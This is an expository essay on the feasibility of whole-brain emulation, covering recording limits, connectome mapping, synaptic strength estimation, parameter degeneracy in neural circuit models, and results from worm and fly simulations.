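The worm's share is low even though it has only 300 neurons. This is because its body, including its brain, bends and stretches as it crawls, so software easily loses track of which cell is which. The recordings in the table come from about 60 freely moving worms and cover about 150 neurons in the head, for 16 minutes per animal.

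The zebrafish comes closest to full coverage, with calcium recordings of about 80% of its brain. In one dataset of over 70,000 neurons, the fish could move its tail but not its head, and the recording lasted about two hours. In every species, recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan. A model fitted to two hours of activity may therefore have no data on behaviour that the animal shows once a day.

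### Why a whole mammalian brain is so hard to record

A larval zebrafish brain is transparent and only about 200 micrometres thick in the direction the microscope scans, while a mouse brain is opaque and several millimetres deep. Marblestone and colleagues calculated what it would take to record all of the mouse brain's roughly 75 million neurons a thousand times a second, and found that every existing method would have to improve by orders of magnitude.

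Heat sets one of the limits. Brain tissue can probably tolerate about 2 °C of warming for a few hours. Blood carries extra heat away, and the warming levels off when the power P that an instrument delivers equals the heat the blood removes:

P = m ρ C f ΔT

Here m is the mass of the brain (0.5 grams), ρ the density of blood (1.05 grams per cubic centimetre), C the heat capacity of blood (3.9 joules per gram per degree) and f the blood flow (0.0093 cubic centimetres per gram of brain per second). For a temperature rise ΔT of 2 °C, P is about 0.04 watts. This is approximate, partly because the calculation leaves out heat lost through the brain's surface.

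Two-photon microscopy, the standard way to image deep in tissue, excites the indicator with pulses of infrared light. Each neuron needs at least one pulse of about 10⁻¹⁰ joules per frame. For roughly 10⁸ neurons and 1,000 frames a second, the total is 10⁸ × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10 watts, or 250 times the limit. Much brighter indicators might reduce this to about 0.1 watts, which is still too much for continuous use. Marblestone and colleagues also consider a hypothetical indicator that produces its own infrared light. It would emit only about 0.0001 watts, but nobody had built one.

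Infrared is necessary because brain tissue scatters visible light. A visible photon typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres before it changes direction, so researchers can't use a camera outside the skull to identify which deep neuron it came from. Infrared light can reach one or two millimetres down. Optical fibres could bring the detectors closer to deeper cells, but the fibres would take up room in the brain.

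Electrodes avoid the problems with light but have a short range. The signal from a spike shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 28 micrometres of distance. If r₀ is that distance and S is the ratio of signal to noise right beside the cell, the furthest detectable neuron is at

r_max = r₀ ln S

With S at 100, the range is about 130 micrometres. Because of the logarithm, making the electrode ten times more sensitive extends the range only to about 190 micrometres. About 130,000 evenly spread electrodes would put every neuron in a mouse brain within range of at least one. But each electrode would pick up about 800 neurons, probably too many for any software to separate. Marblestone and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100 neurons per electrode, which would require 750,000 electrodes. At 10 neurons per electrode, an optimistic figure for the software of 2013, the number rises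 to 7.5 million. A human brain would require more than 800 million electrodes at 100 neurons per electrode.

Each electrode needs a wire to the surface, and each wire displaces tissue. Marblestone and colleagues guess that a brain could tolerate losing 1% of its volume. If the 7.5 million wires average 4 millimetres in length, each could be at most about 0.4 micrometres wide to stay within that limit. They think manufacturers could make wires that thin and don't regard volume as the fundamental obstacle.

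Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic still. In *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, they considered heat, noise and the strength of materials, and argued that engineers should be able to build rigid electrodes that record from essentially every neuron in the cortex. The materials exist, though electrode makers don't normally use them.

Kaszás and colleagues were more pessimistic after examining recent probes, which typically distinguish no more than about three neurons per electrode. At that rate, recording every neuron in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would require 30,667 electrodes on 608 shanks. Each shank, including any tissue damaged beside it, could be at most 4.6 micrometres wide. They think the fundamental constraint is inserting so many thin shanks without killing the cells between them, and they call for entirely new approaches.

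The two papers conflict less than they seem to. An electrode can be manufacturable even if surgeons cannot safely insert thousands of them, and the evidence from real insertions favours Kaszás and colleagues. Neither paper shows that recording every neuron would violate a law of physics. But even recording every neuron in the cortex would miss most of a mammal's neurons, which lie elsewhere.

### Mapping dead tissue

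Structural mapping has gone much further. Electron microscopy has produced complete connectomes of several worms and of adult fruit fly brains. The most recent fly connectome, of a male, includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Several teams have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains at the same resolution, and in 2025 people were still proofreading the reconstructions.

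The largest dense reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey was published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025. It covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had first recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos, so MICrONS is one of the few datasets that combine function and wiring in one individual. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

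The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, or around 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers have identified about 16,000 neurons in it but fully proofread only 104. In the mouse sample, too, software detected the synapses and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Proofreading matters because a single break in a traced axon removes every synapse beyond the break.

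Images of a whole brain would also need far more storage than the model built from them. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, roughly a million times the size of the model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Images of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Recent compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128.

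Expansion microscopy lets a light microscope do similar work. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, pulling the tissue's molecules apart. If a microscope can separate points 500 nanometres apart, expanding the tissue twentyfold brings its effective resolution to 25 nanometres. In mouse cortex, this approach has reached about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace densely packed neurons. Other teams have used expansion to image entire mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but at lower resolution. The method doesn't yet suit the worm, whose tough outer layer keeps out many of the chemical labels.

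The method's main advantage is that researchers can attach a fluorescent label to a chosen protein and see where it is, whereas an electron microscope shows mostly membranes and other dense structures. Labels can also reduce proofreading. In a technique for flies called Bitbow, each neuron produces a random subset of 15 markers (five coloured proteins, each in three parts of the cell), which gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible barcodes. If two pieces of axon on either side of a gap carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron. A fly brain has more neurons than that, so some share a barcode, but these are rarely close enough to be confused.

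### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome can be written as a table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Mineault notes that the table omits the strength of each synapse, the current that passes through it, its delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Some of these are easier to recover than others. For example, images show the length and thickness of an axon, so modellers can estimate how long a spike takes to travel along it, but not the further delay at the synapse.

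The effect of a synapse depends on its receptors as well as its transmitter. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in the mammalian brain, but a leading model of the fly brain treats it as inhibitory because many of the fly's glutamate receptors inhibit the receiving neuron. Someone who knew only that a synapse released glutamate could mistake an inhibitory connection for an excitatory one, or the reverse.

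Ion channels are missing too, as are many gap junctions, which are hard to see unless the resolution is very high.

Experiments on the worm give an idea of how much a connectome misses by omitting neuromodulators. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the animal, and in 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between its neurons. They activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and watched the others by calcium imaging, testing 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to signalling outside the synapses. The worm relies unusually heavily on such signals, so the mismatch may be smaller in other animals, but its connectome is also the best studied.

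### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

Synaptic strength is the quantity that connectomes come closest to supplying. The average response at a synapse is

strength = n × p × q

where n is the number of sites that can release transmitter, p the probability that a site releases a packet when a spike arrives, and q the response to one packet. A larger synapse has room for more release sites and more receptors, which should raise n and q.

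In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues tested whether a synapse's size predicts its strength. In living slices of mouse cortex, they used patch electrodes to find pairs of connected pyramidal neurons and measure how strongly one responded when the other fired. They then used electron microscopy to find every contact between the two cells and measure its size. Strength increased linearly with size. They also estimated that each synapse had at least 2.7 release sites on average, whereas many earlier models had assumed one.

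This is good evidence that a scan can recover much of the variation in strength, and it weakens the claim that connectomes contain only wiring. The evidence covers one type of connection in one area of the mouse brain, and other types of synapse may have a different slope, which researchers would have to measure separately. An image of dead tissue also can't show how a synapse was behaving at a given moment in life, because its release probability p changes within a fraction of a second as the synapse is used, and neuromodulators alter it as well. A model needs an additional rule for those changes.

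Molecular labels could fill some of the gaps. Labelling receptors would help to show whether a synapse excites or inhibits and how quickly, and labelling channel proteins would give a rough idea of their density. Other labels could identify the cell's type, so that modellers could use values from similar cells. But a count of channel proteins is not enough to determine conductance, because cells can chemically modify a channel so that it opens more or less readily, and an ordinary label would not show the change.

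The best way to learn what labels reveal is to measure function, structure and molecules in the same neuron. Dong and Fan (2026) report in Xinhua's *Researchers develop a new platform integrating neurons' function, structure and molecules* that two teams at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a platform in June 2026 that does this. The platform records a neuron in a living brain, traces its shape across the whole brain and then detects molecules in place. Wang Kai, one of the team leaders, said that improving any one of the three measurements tends to interfere with the other two. The structural measurement captures the neuron's shape but does not map its synapses.

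### Whether structure can stand in for function

Mapping a brain's structure is easier to scale up than recording its activity, because preserved tissue can be imaged slowly. Researchers can divide the slices of a brain among many microscopes and image them for years. Imaging ten times slower only makes the project take ten times longer, but recording a living brain ten times slower misses the spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect connectomes of ever larger brains, but they expect recordings of single neurons in those brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future.

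They propose learning how function follows from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both. They would use the combined datasets from their detail-first strategy to derive a rule that predicts a neuron's behavior from its shape, connections and proteins. Applying the rule to a mouse or human connectome would supply values that nobody could record. The Allen Institute (2026), one of whose researchers co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, also expects that emulating a human brain would involve inferring what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

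A small test in zebrafish showed that synapse counts can predict function in at least one circuit. In 2024 Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a part of one fish's brainstem that helps control its eyes. They built a simple model in which the strength of a connection depended on its share of the synapses onto the receiving neuron. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed within each group of neurons, judging by recordings from 20 other fish. However, researchers already understood this circuit well, and earlier experiments had helped to constrain the model. Matching the spread of responses in a group is also easier than predicting what each neuron does.

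Applying a rule from small animals to large ones is riskier. Mineault points out that a fly's behaviour is driven by wiring that is much the same from one fly to the next, while much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. The approach may still work in mammals, since learning works partly by changing the size of synapses, which a microscope can see. But the rule would have to account for synapses that vary far more between individuals, and for differences between species, such as the opposite effects of glutamate in flies and mammals.

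Researchers could test a rule from a fish on mouse and human neurons before applying it to a whole human brain. They can already patch-clamp neurons in mice and in living human tissue that surgeons have removed. If they then imaged and labelled the same cells, they could check the rule's predictions on that sample and correct the rule where needed.

A larger test should come from the zebrafish whose 70,000 neurons appear in the table. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome to follow in about a year, which would let researchers compare connectivity with activity across nearly a whole vertebrate brain. They could derive a rule from half of the neurons and use it to predict the activity of the other half. To support an emulation of that particular fish, the rule would also have to predict how each neuron differs from others of its type.

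## Why recorded activity does not settle the hidden values

When modellers cannot measure a value directly, they can adjust it until the model's activity matches the recordings. But many different sets of values can produce the same activity, a property neuroscientists call degeneracy. A value is identifiable only if the available data determine it, which depends on how much of the system researchers record and whether they can interfere with it.

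### Turing's sealed machine

Turing (1950) gives an early example. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for such a task.

At one reply every two seconds, an investigator would collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years. Those replies would cover less than 0.0002% of the possible inputs, so a list of past answers would be almost useless and the investigator would have to guess the rule. If each unit of storage held one bit, there would be 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible programs.

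Turing was answering people who thought that human behaviour follows no laws. He argued that a failed search for laws does not show that there are none, since the search can also fail on a machine that certainly follows laws. He did not argue that the brain is unknowable.

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved a more general result about machines with a finite number of internal states. His experimenter can only give the machine inputs and read its outputs. For any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. One example is a machine that copies the first until the experiment is over and then gives different outputs.

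Moore also proved that if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states a machine can have, and the machine can get from any state to any other, then a long enough experiment will identify the machine, apart from differences that never affect its outputs. A brain has so many possible states that this guarantee has little practical value.

Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, apply Turing's challenge to neuroscience. They accept that since 1950 researchers have become able to take measurements inside the brain, much as an engineer might measure the charge on components of the Manchester computer while it ran, and that supercomputers can now test thousands of candidate equations a second. But they still think finding all the brain's equations would take far longer than the fifty years some people expected. The candidate equations for Turing's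 program alone might outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, and somebody usually has to propose an equation before a computer can test it. They note that "morality", "consciousness" and "ego" are among the most requested search terms in a Cambridge database of brain equations, and that nobody has an equation for any of them.

Their argument is weaker against emulation than against the search for a mathematical theory of the mind, because an emulation of the kind Sandberg and Bostrom describe needs rules for neurons and synapses, not an equation for morality. Counting the candidates also overstates the work, since one measurement can eliminate a huge number of them. An engineer who could read the computer's storage would have the whole program after 1,000 readings. Brains are also easier to predict than a program that scrambles digits, because similar sights usually produce similar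 responses.

A neuron's voltage results from the values that modellers want, but different sets of values can produce the same voltage. Recording a neuron therefore differs from reading a computer's storage, which contains the program itself.

### A circuit of two neurons

Suppose neuron 1 receives a known outside input u and a signal from neuron 2, while neuron 2 receives a signal only from neuron 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be their levels of activity once the circuit has settled. If a is the strength of the connection from neuron 2 to neuron 1, and b the strength of the one from neuron 1 to neuron 2, then

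r₁ = u + a r₂

r₂ = b r₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r₁ = u + ab r₁, and therefore

r₁ = u/(1 − ab)

Someone who records only neuron 1 can work out the product ab, but not a or b individually. The table shows three circuits in which ab is 0.08.

| a | b | Neuron 1, given input u | Neuron 2, given input u | Neuron 1, when s stimulates neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.087u | 0.435u | 0.217s |
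| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.087u | 0.217u | 0.435s |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.087u | 0.870u | 0.109s |

Recording neuron 2 as well distinguishes the circuits, because r₂/r₁ equals b. The experimenter could also switch off u and stimulate neuron 2 with a known input s. The second equation becomes r₂ = b r₁ + s, so r₁ = as/(1 − ab), which has a different value in each of the three circuits.

Even a recording of every neuron in a circuit can leave the strength of a connection undetermined when the outside input is unknown, as it often is for a neuron deep in the brain. Suppose an experimenter records 1.087 from neuron 1 and 0.435 from neuron 2. The ratio shows that b, the strength of the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2, is 0.4. But a, the strength of the connection from neuron 2 to neuron 1, could be 0.2 with an outside input of 1 to neuron 1, or 0.5 with an input of 0.87. Stimulation is especially useful here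 because it can distinguish the two cases. Adding a small known input s to neuron 2 would raise neuron 1's activity by 0.217s in the first case and 0.625s in the second.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

A small cluster of neurons in lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts that drives stomach muscles. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) examines how precisely the values in this circuit must be set to produce the rhythm.

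The researchers simplified the circuit to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers that fire after it in a fixed order. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of the first follower and six of the second, each with different ion-channel conductances. Seven synapses joined the neurons, and each could be set to one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a level that almost completely controlled the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

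About a fifth of the models, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. Only 452,516 models, 2.2% of the total, fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature. These still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

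More precise recordings would have helped only partly. The researchers chose a fast, a medium and a slow model from those that remained and looked for others that matched each one to within 10% on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 models, and within these groups the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range.

Still, the rhythm revealed a lot about the hidden values. Almost 98% of the models failed the stricter test, and nearly all those that passed had a weak synapse from the first follower to the second, as real animals do. The study also used simplified neurons and considered the circuit in only one chemical state. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring the models to respond correctly to neuromodulators could narrow the range further.

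### Why average values can fail

Modellers often average measurements from many cells or animals. Prinz and colleagues point out that this treats the differences between animals as experimental noise, when they may be an essential feature of the nervous system.

In the two-neuron circuit, averaging two sets of values that give the same r₁ can produce a different r₁. A circuit with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8 gives r₁ = 1.087u, and so does one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Averaging the two gives a = b = 0.45, which raises the product ab from 0.08 to about 0.20 and r₁ to 1.254u.

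In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in a model neuron with five kinds of voltage-dependent conductance. They varied the conductances at random and selected the versions that fired one spike at the peak of each slow wave of voltage. Then they built a neuron with the group's average conductances, and it fired three spikes per wave. The combinations that produced one spike formed a curved region in the space of possible values, and their average lay outside it, as the centre of a crescent can lie outside the crescent.

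This is a problem for modellers who want to give every neuron of one type the same values. Average values may work for some types, but modellers cannot assume so without checking how the resulting neuron behaves. It is safer to copy a complete set of values from one real cell of that type, which preserves the balance between them, but this requires measuring many conductances in the same cell.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

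A recording can determine a combination of values without determining any of them individually. In the two-neuron circuit, recording neuron 1 determines the product ab but not the ratio a/b. Modellers call a combination "stiff" if small changes to it noticeably alter the output, and "sloppy" if even large changes barely alter it.

Let E be the mismatch between a model and the data. Near the best fit,

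E ≈ E_min + ½ Σ λ_k z_k²

where z_k is the distance moved along combination k, and λ_k is the stiffness of that combination. If the data can't distinguish models whose mismatch is within ε of the minimum, z_k is uncertain by about √(2ε/λ_k). A combination that is a million times less stiff is therefore a thousand times more uncertain.

In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models from systems biology, mostly of networks of interacting molecules. All were sloppy, with stiffnesses typically spread over a factor of a million or more. A sloppy model can still make good predictions when most of its individual parameters are poorly known. They achieved this with a model of how cells respond to growth factors by fitting all its parameters together. But they found that separate measurements of each parameter would have to be extremely precise and nearly complete to predict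 as well, because small errors in stiff combinations can greatly affect the predictions.

Neural circuits are also more sensitive to some changes than to others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models of the pyloric circuit that had different parameters but similar outputs. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels.

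A small error in a stiff direction can matter a lot, as a model of monkey cortex shows. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) simulated the vision-related areas of macaque cortex, using integrate-and-fire neurons and the available anatomical data. At first, many neurons in the deeper layers hardly fired. Raising the outside input to those layers by a few per cent pushed the network into a state with unrealistically high firing rates.

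The researchers then worked backwards from the activity they wanted. They used equations for the average firing rate of each group of neurons to calculate which connections to change so that the deep layers would fire without making the network unstable. Small changes were enough to produce realistic rates. The anatomical data were too uncertain to settle these connections, so the researchers used knowledge of normal activity to help choose them.

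Activity can sometimes prove that a synapse exists even when it leaves the synapse's strength open. An example from Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, has two neurons that feed a third, whose activity is

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of their synapses. Suppose y is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The first observation requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the second requires w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0. Infinitely many pairs satisfy both conditions, but in all of them w₂ is at least 0.5. The second synapse must therefore exist and be excitatory, while the first could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent.

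Biswas and Fitzgerald extend this method to large networks with feedback. It assumes access to all the relevant neurons and leaves out neuromodulators.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

Unrecorded neurons can lead researchers to infer connections that do not exist. Someone who did not know about neuron 2 in the two-neuron circuit would find that r₁ = u + 0.08r₁ and might conclude that neuron 1 excites itself.

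Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate formula for such errors. The apparent connection between two recorded neurons is the real one plus a correction for every route between them through unrecorded neurons. If the only such route from neuron 1 to neuron 2 runs through neuron 3, then

apparent J₂₁ = J₂₁ + J₂₃ γ₃ J₃₁/(1 − γ₃ J₃₃)

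J_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and γ₃ is how strongly neuron 3 responds to a change in its input. J₃₃ describes how neuron 3's recent spikes affect it. Suppose neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3 with a strength of 0.5 each, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with a strength of −0.8. If γ₃ is 1 and J₃₃ is 0, the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 appears to be 0.1 when it is really 0.5.

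The full formula also includes timing. In this circuit, the direct signal arrives before the one through neuron 3, so neuron 1 seems to excite neuron 2 and then inhibit it, although no single synapse does both. Brinkman and colleagues report that this pattern qualitatively matches measurements from a real circuit of the same kind.

The size of the errors in a large random network depends on the strength of its synapses. Unrecorded neurons have little effect on the apparent connections if typical strengths shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of neurons N grows, but a large effect if they shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, as Brinkman and colleagues say experiments have found. Researchers also cannot recover the real wiring by running the formula backwards, because different circuits can produce nearly identical apparent connections.

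Recording every neuron would not completely solve the problem. In 2020 Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed that, in strongly interconnected networks, even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell tend to infer connections between neurons that are merely correlated. The errors arise when the equations used for inference differ from how the network works, as they always will to some extent for a brain. Das and Fiete suggested recording while an outside signal suppresses the circuit, pushing it far from its usual state.

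Predicting a network's output is much easier than working out its wiring. Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded random subsets of the units in one layer and trained a second network to predict the output from those recordings. Recording about 20% of a layer at a time worked nearly as well as recording all of it, and combining many small recordings partly made up for the lack of larger ones. But the second network had a different structure and its own weights, so its success did not reveal the weights of the first.

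Part of a single neuron can also be hidden. In *Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision*, Oujbara, Ambrosio and Aziz-Alaoui (2026) tried to reconstruct the voltage in a simulated neuron's cell body by combining a recording of its dendrite with the neuron's equations. Without any readings from the cell body, the reconstruction contained no spikes. With readings at 1% of the time points, the method recovered every spike, and with 5% it also estimated two of the cell body's main conductances to within 0.1%.

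*Data assimilation for estimating electrophysiology simultaneously with connectivity within a biological neuronal network* (Armstrong, 2019) estimated 24 parameters at once in a simulated circuit of three neurons, including the strengths of all six synapses and the densities of the ion channels. The method worked when Armstrong recorded the voltage of all three neurons and stimulated them with chaotic currents, which vary constantly without repeating.

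These two studies show that a few well-chosen measurements can determine many values, at least in favourable conditions. Both used data generated from equations that the method already had, which avoided the mismatch that Das and Fiete warned about. To reduce redundancy, Armstrong also left out two kinds of ion channel found in the real cells, which made the simulated circuit less degenerate than the real one.

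### What a connectome adds

A connectome can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Suppose microscope images of the two-neuron circuit show 10 synapses from neuron 2 to neuron 1, and 20 from neuron 1 to neuron 2. If every synapse has the same unknown strength k, then a = 10k and b = 20k. Recording neuron 1 shows that ab = 0.08, so 200k² = 0.08 and k = 0.02. Of the three circuits in the table, only the one with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 fits.

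But if the two neurons differ in how strongly they respond to each synapse, there are two unknown strengths instead of one, and the ambiguity returns. Recording neuron 2 removes it again.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in larger networks. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to stand for a brain with a known connectome. A second, the "student", had the same connectome but different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

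The connectome alone was often not enough to reproduce the teacher's activity. A student with the teacher's wiring could perform the same task with different internal activity. But when the researchers also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity could match the teacher's even in neurons they had not recorded. They can also use their theory to identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

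A connectome helps so much partly because a network usually has far fewer neurons than possible connections. A network of 1,000 neurons could have up to a million connections. If researchers know all of those and lack only two values for each neuron, 2,000 unknowns remain. Each neuron's recorded activity also provides some information about the unrecorded neurons that affect it.

This is the best theoretical reason to think that degeneracy won't prevent emulation, but it has limits. The student and teacher follow the same kind of equations, and the student can match the teacher's activity without recovering all its hidden values. Even if recording 1% of neurons were enough, a mouse would still require recordings from about 700,000, which only slow calcium imaging can reach, and a human about 860 million, far more than any current method can record.

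Studies with biological data also suggest that wiring provides useful but incomplete information about neural activity. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks* (2026) used data from mouse cortex to guide the training of artificial networks. The wiring influenced the networks' activity but did not uniquely determine it, and data on the real neurons' behavior was decisive. The study covered only excitatory neurons, so it may have underestimated what a complete wiring diagram could contribute. Similarly, the model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* needed both the connectome and training on a visual task to predict which direction of motion neurons respond to.

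*Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* provides the strongest evidence that wiring predicts activity. It compressed a connectome into a simpler map of how neurons relate to each other. A linear model based on this map explained 68% of the variation in how similar neurons' activity was, compared with 56% for a similar model based on the full connectome. Much of the fine detail therefore seems unnecessary for predicting which neurons behave alike, but an emulation would also have to predict what each neuron does and when.

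### Whether the undetermined values matter

A supporter of emulation can reply that modellers don't need to know values that make no difference to activity. If 452,516 versions of the lobster circuit produce a normal rhythm, perhaps modellers can use any of them.

Modellers know only that the hidden values made no difference in the conditions they recorded. This does not show that the values would make no difference under other conditions. Moore's theorem shows that machines that behave identically in one experiment can differ in the next.

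Suppose a drug adds 0.1 to a in each of the three two-neuron circuits. Neuron 1's activity rises from 1.087u to 1.136u, 1.111u and 1.190u respectively. If damage instead reduces a by 0.1, the activity falls to 1.042u, 1.064u and u. But a drug that doubles a would change neuron 1's activity equally in all three circuits, because ab would double in each. Whether the hidden values matter therefore depends on how the new condition acts on the circuit.

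Many drugs act directly on the values that recordings do not determine. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) notes that spike times rarely reveal which combination of channel densities produced them, and that neuromodulators and medicines target such properties. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same perturbation if their internal values differ. Two models could therefore match a patient's recorded activity equally well but predict different responses to an anaesthetic.

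Hidden differences between living circuits can also appear when conditions change. In 2012 Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the pyloric circuits of crabs. At moderate temperatures, the order and relative timing of the bursts were similar from animal to animal. Above about 23 °C the differences between animals grew, and at more extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down. A model fitted to a crab's rhythm at 11 °C could reproduce that rhythm accurately and still mispredict the temperature at which it would fail.

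A model that matches the brain well on one task may match it poorly on another. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained artificial networks to move a simulated arm and compared them with recordings from motor cortex. On two reaching tasks, networks first trained on reaching in general resembled the recordings more closely than networks trained only on the task. On a third task, which required two reaches in a row, the networks trained only on the task resembled the recordings more closely.

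Modellers could test a wider range of behaviour, but this may not determine the hidden values either. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues compared 3,400 artificial networks trained on four tasks. On more complex tasks, the networks' activity was more alike but their connection strengths differed more. Modellers who use harder tasks may therefore learn more about what the neurons do but remain just as uncertain about the strengths of their synapses.

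Building more biology into a model seems to help it predict what happens under new conditions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, by Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, compared standard artificial networks with biologically constrained ones. The constrained networks better predicted what happens when researchers use light to switch neurons on or off, even though they had not been trained on those interventions.

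The reply is least convincing for memory. Someone may go for years without thinking about a childhood holiday, and the synapses that store the memory may have no detectable effect on a few hours of recorded activity. Modellers could then give those synapses many different strengths and still match the recording, but most of the resulting emulations would not remember the holiday. For these synapses, a scan of the brain's structure is more useful than a recording, because a microscope can measure a synapse's size whether or not it was active.

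## What models of the worm and the fly have shown

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Its wiring diagram, published in 1986, was the first connectome of any animal. Forty years later, nobody has built an accepted emulation of the worm. The fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons, and a map of its whole adult brain appeared only in 2024. Yet simple models based on that map have made many correct predictions about how parts of the fly's brain work.

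### The data that worm models lacked

The worm's connectome, like any other, leaves out the strength and timing of its connections. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier warning by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that without such information, nobody could get from the wiring "to the dynamics of even two neurons".

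The best-known attempt to simulate the whole worm is OpenWorm, an open-source project. Its contributors knew enough about the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming to build a realistic body. For the neurons, they began listing which ion channels each cell has. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, they also read values off published plots of electrical recordings and used search algorithms to tune the channel models. Haspel and colleagues praise the project but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". Nobody had done the experiments needed to measure the neurons' values, and the contributors could not infer them from the worm's behaviour, because many different sets of values produce the same movements.

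Later models have done better at behaviour, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with simulated bodies now reproduce specific behaviours. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, ran a model nervous system, a body and an environment in a closed loop, so that each movement changed what the worm sensed next. The simulated worm followed a zigzag path towards an attractive target, as real worms do. But realistic crawling is weak evidence that a model's neurons work like the worm's, for the same reason that behaviour could not supply OpenWorm's values.

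### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the spread of signals. Across 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time and watched the others, covering about two-thirds of all possible pairs of neurons in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those tested, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

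The wiring partly predicted which neurons affected which others. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show a detectable effect than pairs joined only through other neurons, and the chance fell as the number of steps between them grew. But many directly connected pairs showed no detectable effect.

A direct comparison with synapse counts would be unfair, because a signal can also reach a neuron by indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome, estimating the sign of each connection from gene activity, and stimulated its neurons one by one. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the agreement across all pairs was very poor. The simulation's R² was below 0, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score of a rule that gives every pair the same average response.

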